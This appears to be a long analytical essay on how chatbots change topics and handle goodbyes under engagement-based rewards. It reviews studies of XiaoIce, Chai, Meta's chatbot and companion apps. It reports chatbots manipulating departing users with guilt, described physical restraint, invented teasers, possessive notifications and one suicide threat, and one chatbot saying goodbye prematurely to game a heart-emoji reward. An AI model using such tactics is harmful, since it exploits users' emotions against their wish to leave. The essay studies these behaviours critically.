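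Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate this number. A reply like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may get another turn out of the user, but few people want to come back to a chatbot that keeps saying it. They therefore averaged sessions over one to six months, so that a trick that drove users away would eventually lower the score. They also kept skills that finished a task quickly. These shortened sessions at first, but the researchers expected useful skills to earn users' trust.

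Averaging over months guards well against annoying replies but less well against replies that keep people talking longer than they would like, since someone who stays up too late with a chatbot every night still raises the average.

A component called the Topic Manager decided at each turn whether XiaoIce should change the subject. It was more likely to change the subject if XiaoIce had nothing new to say, or if the user's messages were becoming bland, such as "OK", "I see" and "go on". To choose a new topic, it ranked the options by how relevant they were to the conversation, how fresh and popular they were, how well they matched the user's interests, and how often other users had accepted them. In a month-long test, the Topic Manager added 0.5 turns per session to XiaoIce's general chat.

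Much of this matches what people do. They often start something new when a topic runs down, and they prefer topics that follow from the talk so far. But people usually say "go on" to ask for more of the same topic, and "OK" may be a step towards goodbye. The Topic Manager could only change the topic or keep it, so a user's "OK" could not lead to the end of the conversation.

One of the published conversations shows how this could work. A user who is nervous about a singing competition says "Okay, I am going to bed." XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, and adds that it is going to see its idol, a singer called Ashin, in its dreams. He asks whether it likes Ashin that much. XiaoIce brings up one of Ashin's songs, sends it to him, and offers to remind him about concert tickets. The conversation continues for nine turns after he says he is going to bed.

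Zhou and colleagues present the new topic as a response to signs that the user was about to leave. But he asked the question that reopened the conversation, and he called the song touching, so he may have been glad he stayed. The same paper shows XiaoIce exchanging "Good night" with a user on another night without delay. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often XiaoIce kept people up.

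Some recent work still assumes that a good reply keeps the conversation going. In *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2026), a small language model rewrites its replies to be more engaging, which means both novel and likely to encourage the user to continue. The examples of what to avoid are "laconic and passive" replies, which would be hard to distinguish from a simple "Take care."

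### Chai's reward for a reply

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would keep users talking. The chatbot wrote four possible replies at each turn, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

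The training labels came from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. A later version required two more messages. The company could label millions of replies this way without paying anyone to read them.

These labels count every successful goodbye as a failure. If the chatbot writes "Sleep well" and the user goes to sleep, no message follows, so the label is 0. The two-message version can also penalise a good answer. If a user asks for the name of a film, gets it, writes "thanks" and leaves, only one message follows the answer, so the answer is also labelled 0.

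Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models on separate groups of new users over thirty days and compared them with a group whose app had no reward model. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for another. The third predicted whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
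| --- | --- | --- |
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If the average conversation had been five turns, a 23.6% increase would correspond to raising *p* from 0.80 to about 0.84.

Rewarding replies that kept users talking lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Asking for a different reply is a clear objection, and rewarding replies that users accepted without one brought back about twice as many extra users. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the combined reward's advantage over the reward for accepted replies could be due to chance. Still, the results count against the assumption that longer conversations and returning users are signs of the same thing.

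Chai's data also show that the simple model, in which every user has the same fixed chance of replying, fails for long conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500. Under the model, fewer than one in a trillion would be that long. Some users are evidently much more likely to continue than others. Because a few very long conversations can distort an average, Irvine and colleagues excluded any with more than 100 messages. Their gains in length therefore don't measure the effect on the heaviest users, who might be harmed most by an agent that is hard to stop talking to.

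The study doesn't report which topic moves became more common. The reward model may have favoured questions, flattery, cliffhangers or simply better writing.

### Which topic moves come under pressure

Of the five criteria, closing conflicts most directly with a reward for length, because a well-handled goodbye ends the conversation, and uptake is second. When a user answers "Not really" to a question about films, an agent that drops the subject risks ending the conversation, while one that asks about television gets another chance at a reply.

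A system rewarded for long conversations still has a reason to choose topics that fit, because a question unrelated to the conversation gives the user a reason to leave. XiaoIce's designers wanted long sessions and made relevance one of the criteria for choosing a topic. A user whose sister's surgery has been postponed would probably write more if the agent asked about the sister than about films.

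Rewarding long conversations has a mixed effect on placement. An agent that cuts people off may lose them, so the reward can encourage it to listen while they have more to say. Zhou and colleagues also gave XiaoIce this aim. But once a topic is finished, the same reward favours starting another over letting the conversation end.

Marking a new topic probably matters less, because "by the way" encourages the user neither to stay nor to leave. The exception is an announcement that something interesting is coming, which marks a new topic and also gives the user a reason to wait for it.

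### When the reward favours goodbyes

Replacing length with another measure of what users like doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart emojis, which users could attach to any reply. Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one.

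The researchers trained two versions with rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, weighting hearts more heavily in one, and tested both on real users. The version with the heavier weight earned 28% more hearts, roughly 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

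Some of the goodbyes came far too early. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. In another, it repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

This is the receptionist's mistake of closing a call while the caller still needs something. A reward for length would have discouraged it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, so that "bye" would earn credit when a user might reasonably expect the conversation to end.

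### Offers at the end of an answer

Chatbots often finish an answer by offering to do something more. Such an offer is usually well placed when the answer is complete. It works as a topic proffer, which the user can decline by ignoring. It may also save the user the trouble of asking, for example when the chatbot offers to turn a recipe into a shopping list.

Users need to know what an offer would give them before they can decide whether to stay. The news site Particle.news reported that a March 2026 change to ChatGPT reduced endings such as "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three things that…". Users had complained that these were annoying and designed for engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. Like "there's something I've been wanting to tell you", these endings hold back what the user would get, though the three things could have gone in the answer if they were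 useful.

The complaints don't show why ChatGPT wrote teasers or how many users took up the offers. OpenAI might have rewarded ChatGPT for keeping conversations going, or the teasers might have come from training on ratings that nobody connected with conversation length.

The evidence on questions in general is better. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) covers the questions that chatbots asked in four collections of conversations. It separates questions that invite the user to think, such as "What assumptions are you making?", from questions that help with a task or keep the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?" Only 17–28% invited the user to think. Among the other questions in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, those that kept the conversation going were one of the largest groups.

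They then showed 50 people a series of user messages, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, a thoughtful question, and a more routine question. People most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often picked the thoughtful question as the reply that would make them curious. They were most open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work.

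Borah and colleagues combined the judgments on 93 of the thoughtful questions and found that 18 were clearly useful, 39 were clearly not, and the rest were uncertain. The study is a limited test of appended offers because its conversations come from older models and its routine questions included both offers to continue and requests for clarification. Participants also chose between an answer and a question, whereas an appended offer comes with an answer.

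An offer of more help doesn't always prolong a conversation. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), which tested language models as partners for small talk, lines such as "if there's anything else I can help you with, feel free to ask" were dead ends. Participants also struggled to follow replies that contained several questions on different topics. An agent rewarded only for length would therefore still need to choose its questions carefully.

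### What companies say and what they do

OpenAI has publicly rejected time spent as a goal. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is another engagement metric.

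In the same post, OpenAI introduced reminders during long sessions, worded as a question about whether it is a good time for a break. Like a caller's "Are you busy?", the question gives users an easy way out, so they don't have to create one themselves. OpenAI did not report how many users took the break.

OpenAI repeated its position in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced its plans for advertising: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It promised that advertisements would not influence answers and planned to place them below answers for some users. According to an undated OpenAI help page, advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. If advertisements appeared at a steady rate, a third more answers would mean a third more opportunities to show one. That gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, but it isn't evidence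 that the company has acted on it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to make people interact with it more. OpenAI has acknowledged that a 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable. It withdrew the update and said it had changed how it uses feedback. Both accounts concern agreeableness, so they are only indirect evidence about topic moves.

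*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and not through compulsion. The document is more than publicity because Anthropic uses it in training, but it can't show how Claude behaves when a user says "okay". OpenAI makes a similar point about its published rules for ChatGPT, which it calls partly a description of the model's behaviour and partly a target.

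In 2023, Irvine and colleagues at the companion company Chai wrote openly that companies will often aim to optimise retention, and argued that a chatbot built for casual talk should above all be engaging and entertaining. Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, so if conversations grew longer, more of these users would reach the limit. The company's aims may have changed since then.

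### Whether length tracks value

Engagement metrics are more defensible than their reputation suggests. People tend to stay with things they enjoy, and in the Alexa Prize, bots with longer conversations generally had better ratings. Someone who lives alone and talks to a companion app for an hour each evening may be getting what she wants from it, and a developer who treated her long conversations as a fault would be overruling her own judgment of what is good for her.

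The alternatives to conversation length also have problems. On Chai, 84% of user ratings were the maximum of four stars, so they do little to distinguish good replies from adequate ones. Few users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts at all, whereas length can be measured for every conversation.

Retention is probably the better of the two engagement metrics, because a user who returns the next day has had time to decide, rather than simply answering a question the agent has just asked. Han and colleagues found that when hearts made up a ten-percentage-point higher share of a new user's first-day reactions, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The link is modest, but it connects retention with something users chose to express.

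Conversation length, however, also depends on things that have little to do with what an agent says. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. To separate the effect of waiting from the effect of a difficult question, the study used days when the same models were slow for other visitors too. Doubling the wait for the first answer reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on whether they returned within a week. Chai deliberately delayed its chatbot's replies by one second, which shortened conversations by 3%.

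These effects are small enough for a developer to correct for, but it is harder to correct for conversations that are long because something has gone wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat logs of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

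Such messages may not have made the conversations longer, since people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to bring up love or consciousness. But the cause makes little difference at first to a developer who selects replies by conversation length. A reward model trained on these conversations could learn to favour declarations of love because more messages tended to follow them.

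XiaoIce's makers took long sessions as proof of its value to users. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) gives examples, including a session in China that lasted 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, or about four turns a minute. The user may have been enjoying the conversation or unable to stop, and its length doesn't show which. Anthropic has looked for more direct signs by classifying conversations with Claude for attachment and dependence, for example when a user tells Claude, "I don't know who I am with you." These labels can also be wrong, but using them alongside length would give developers some way to tell whether a user in a long conversation is devoted or distressed.

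## What agents do when users try to leave

A goodbye is a much clearer sign that a user wants to stop than the length of the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes. They counted how often people say goodbye to chatbots, recorded the replies of six apps, and then tested some of those replies on volunteers.

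### How often people say goodbye to a chatbot

The researchers searched three collections of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. The figure was 11.5% for 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% for 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The researchers later write that nearly a quarter of users of the three apps signal their departure, but that fits only Cleverbot, and the share across all three collections is 12.8% of conversations.

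Most people therefore leave without a word, as some did with robots. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. On Flourish, each extra message raised the odds of a farewell by about 4%, and the rate passed 50% in very long conversations. De Freitas and colleagues infer that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye. Their method may explain some of the increase, because they searched whole conversations and "bye" has more places to appear in a long one. Either way, an agent that handles goodbyes badly will do so mostly with its heaviest users.

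### What six companion apps replied

The "1,200 real farewells" in the paper's abstract were simulated. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges with each chatbot. The researchers then sent a farewell picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the chatbot's next reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. Two coders checked the replies for emotional manipulation and agreed almost perfectly.

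PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none in 200 replies, though its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The first version of the paper put the overall rate at 43%. The later version gives 37.4%, which is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31%, so leaving it out can't explain the fall from 43%. The later version's closing discussion still uses the phrase "nearly half", probably left over from the earlier figure.

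| Tactic | Example | Share of the 374 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Mentions a selfie and asks if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes grabbing the user's arm, then "No, you're not going" | 13% |
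| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

A friend might also say "You're leaving already?", and the study has no human comparison to show how often people respond this way. But even if every reply labelled as premature exit, like this one, were harmless, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still be manipulative.

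The reason the apps differ is less clear. De Freitas and colleagues chose Flourish as a contrast because its maker is a public benefit corporation and the app focuses on well-being, whereas the other five earn more when people use them more. Yet Chai, whose makers had openly trained chatbots to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. Its system may have changed since then, or rewarding length may not teach a chatbot these tactics.

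On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character written as a jealous lover might grab someone's arm because it fits the role. Role-play is a weaker explanation for Replika, which offers a single companion. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether training, developers' instructions or something else produced the replies.

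### Why the tactics are hard to ignore

The farewells on the list, such as "It's time for me to head out", are announcements like "I've got to go". The agent then has one turn, in which it can accept the farewell by saying "Okay, take care", but an agent using any of the six tactics does something else with that turn.

Several agents respond to a goodbye by starting a new adjacency pair, with a question such as "You're just going to leave?" or an offer to show a selfie. A user who then closes the app leaves the question or offer unanswered, which people ordinarily treat as rude. The goodbye had brought the conversation to a point where silence was acceptable, but after the agent's question or offer it no longer is.

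Emotional neglect instead appeals to the user's pity. When a companion says it needs the user, the user can no longer make a considerate exit like "I'll let you go", because leaving now appears to harm it.

### What the replies did in experiments

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three online experiments with American adults. The three samples add up to 3,458 participants, though the abstract gives 3,300. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send a farewell, such as "I'm going to head off now". Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know they would be paid for the extra time.

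In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same tactics or a neutral reply. They rated whether they would consider giving up the app on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to give up the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
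| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics tested in the experiment kept people in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that all six categories did so, but the experiment didn't test the sixth, ignoring the farewell.

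The fear-of-missing-out reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," produced the paper's best-known result, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a plain goodbye. In absolute terms, the reply gained Jessie a little over three messages and about 80 seconds.

Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read about 250 conversations in which people had written again after one of the tactics, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. An agent that just says goodbye accepts the user's bid to leave, so the user doesn't need to say more. When Jessie didn't accept the bid, people made it again, like the boy calling his father, and so treated an acceptance as missing.

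This is more direct evidence for the closing criterion than the recordings of people walking away from robots, because it shows how users react when a machine does not let them end the conversation. However, participants had been instructed to send their first goodbye. Each repeated goodbye would have raised an engagement metric.

People were also surprisingly polite when the agent objected to their goodbye, given that users sometimes give smart speakers bare commands. About 43% of those who wrote again softened their reply or added a courtesy. After Jessie "grabbed" one participant's arm, the participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less patient, and one wrote, "weirdo..."

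### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

After the first experiment, participants rated how Jessie's reply had made them feel. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger was associated with more messages and more words for every tactic, but not with more time, which is consistent with people writing a sharp reply and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. These participants had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier, so guilt might matter more with a companion someone has known for months.

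The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with a plain goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The length of the chat made no difference. The hook kept people talking to Jessie, but they didn't enjoy it more. Average curiosity was about 68 out of 100 after the hook and 51 after a plain goodbye, while average enjoyment was about 57 after both.

The effect of the replies is well established, because the researchers assigned them at random. The role of each feeling is less certain, because the researchers measured feelings only afterwards and people who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment.

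### An afterthought or a hook

"Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is similar to how people raise a topic late in a conversation, as with the radio caller's compliment or the news of Ada's death. An agent sometimes has something to add late too, so banning the phrase would also block legitimate uses.

One difference is what the other person has just said. Unlike an "okay" at the end of a topic, "I'm going to head off now" doesn't invite a new topic, and every farewell De Freitas and colleagues quote is of this kind. The radio caller was also delaying their own departure, whereas the apps were delaying the user's.

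Another difference is that there was something to say about Ada. Jessie's line, the reply that held people longest, announced news that didn't exist. The line came from the researchers, so GPT-4 presumably had to invent the "one more thing" when a participant asked what it was.

If it is unclear whether the agent has something real to mention, its response to a second goodbye can help settle the question. A friend who says "one more thing" and hears "I really have to run" will normally let it wait. The audit recorded only the first reply to each goodbye, so it can't show whether any of the apps would have accepted a second goodbye.

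In the experiment, after a participant had tried to leave, an agent called Jessie asked, "Don't I matter to you at all?" and later said, "I fear being left alone again." The participant kept reassuring it, saying, "You have been more than enough." The researchers built Jessie to imitate a companion app, so the exchange shows what such an agent could do to a polite person but is not evidence of what any company's product does.

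### What the tactics cost companies

A company might drop these tactics on its own if they drove users away. In the last experiment, emotional neglect and restraint made people more inclined to give up the app, to warn others about it and to think that its maker deserved to be sued. Pressure to respond also made people more inclined to give up the app and to warn others about it.

The hook had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although people saw it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore have reason to remove the arm-grabbing replies and keep the "one more thing" hook. In the audit, the category that includes the hook made up about 6% of the five apps' replies, so companies had not yet settled on the tactic that appears to work best for them.

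Participants saw the hook once, in an exchange with a fictional app. Repetition may make it more irritating, as ChatGPT's teasers were to some users. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate. If so, the hook should work less well on users who have learned to recognise it.

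### Sixteen young adults with AI partners

Participants in the experiments were strangers to the agent and had only 15 minutes to get acquainted with it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen shared parts of their chat histories. Some used companion apps such as Replika, and others used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

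Participants reported that their companions kept asking follow-up questions. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, talked about it, and said that her words had helped. Chen and Hiniker point out that the conversation could naturally have stopped there. Instead, the companion asked him to say more about how he was feeling now, offered to "sweet-talk" him instead, and added, "I've got all the time for you." The questions were on topic, but they gave him no easy point at which to say "okay" and leave.

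They also treat another companion's message as coaxing. When its user left for school, it wrote, "Now go enjoy your day, okay?" and added that it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. By the closing criterion, this is a good goodbye because it accepts that he is leaving and makes an arrangement, as callers do with "See you Wednesday". It would become pressure if the companion reproached him for not coming back that evening.

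While a woman was visiting her boyfriend, her AI companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was "with a person and not me right now". Notifications let an agent start a conversation as well as prolong one, so respecting a goodbye also means leaving the user alone afterwards.

In the most alarming case, a woman wanted to break up with a Character.ai companion that had become possessive, and it told her, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." Another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill figure from a book. The woman said that the threat scared her even though she knew the companion wasn't a real person, and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

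One participant said that when she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her and she had to win him back. This used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

A study of only 16 people can show that something happens but not how often. Even if the users had been chosen randomly, one threat of suicide among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%. But Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had posted about their relationships. The participants also decided which chats to share.

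The study gives good evidence of how these moves feel to people who care about the agent, which Jessie's visitors couldn't report. It gives weaker evidence for Chen and Hiniker's claim that companies design companions to hold on to users, because users' reports can't establish what the designers intended. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes the same kind of study, with 16 participants recruited in the same places. It probably reports on the same people, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

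### Benchmarks for retention tactics

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people against their own intentions, often for profit. One of its six categories is user retention. Across 14 models, an average of 77% of replies in that category showed the pattern, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all 14 models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

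The benchmark counts a reply as "retention" if it tries to foster a sense of friendship, which has little to do with leaving. The users in its prompts ask for friendship. One who has had a rough day and has nobody to talk to says that they "could really use a friend right now". A model could fail by replying warmly to someone who wants company, yet still let users leave when they say goodbye.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts to test 31 behaviours connected with companionship. All four models tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same benchmark's measure of retention and engagement to replies that follow a personal disclosure, when a follow-up question may be just what the user wants.

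HumaneBench, which Built In describes as a test of whether models protect human well-being, includes respect for the user's attention. ForkLog reports that models encouraged people to continue even after hours of conversation, without instructions to do so. This behavior is closer to the closing criterion, but a long conversation is only indirect evidence that the user wants to stop.

The most recent results come from MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which covers ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time. The benchmark tests each behaviour in six scenarios per model, or 60 conversations in total, so if the figure refers to a single behaviour, only one conversation passed. The sample is small, but 59 failures leave little doubt that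 soliciting engagement is common under these conditions.

The simulated user secretly tries to draw out the bad behaviour, and experts judged that 71% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model. MIT Media Lab warns that the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The failure rate also doesn't separate good invitations to continue from bad ones. "Do you want to tell me more?" is well placed after a user says her sister's surgery is off again, but after "I've got to go" it fails to close the conversation. None of these published scores isolates what a model does after a goodbye, so the audit by De Freitas and colleagues remains the most relevant measurement, although it covers only companion apps.

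### What the law covers

De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit existing legal definitions. The US Federal Trade Commission describes dark patterns as practices that obscure, subvert or impair consumers' autonomy, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques. However, the researchers cite no ruling that applies the FTC's description or the Act to a chatbot's goodbye. The hook would probably be the hardest tactic to regulate this way, because it is polite and the people who read it saw little harm in it.

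Online dating provides a partial precedent. Chen and Hiniker describe the Commission's action against Match Group, which tried to bring people back or sell them a subscription by notifying them that someone liked them. The resulting order restricted deceptive advertising and required the company to make cancelling simpler. Like "one more thing", the notifications held back the part that the user would want to know.

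Lawmakers have also begun to write rules specifically for companion chatbots. MIT Media Lab says its earlier research helped inspire California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243. Sixth Tone reports in *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* that a Chinese central government policy banning AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July.

A rule about dependence is much broader than a rule about goodbyes, because dependence builds up over months and an agent could cause it while ending every conversation gracefully. The broader rule can also cause endings that users don't want. Sixth Tone reports that a user named Li lost a companion of nearly two years when the platform announced it was shutting the companion down, and that the loss felt like a breakup.
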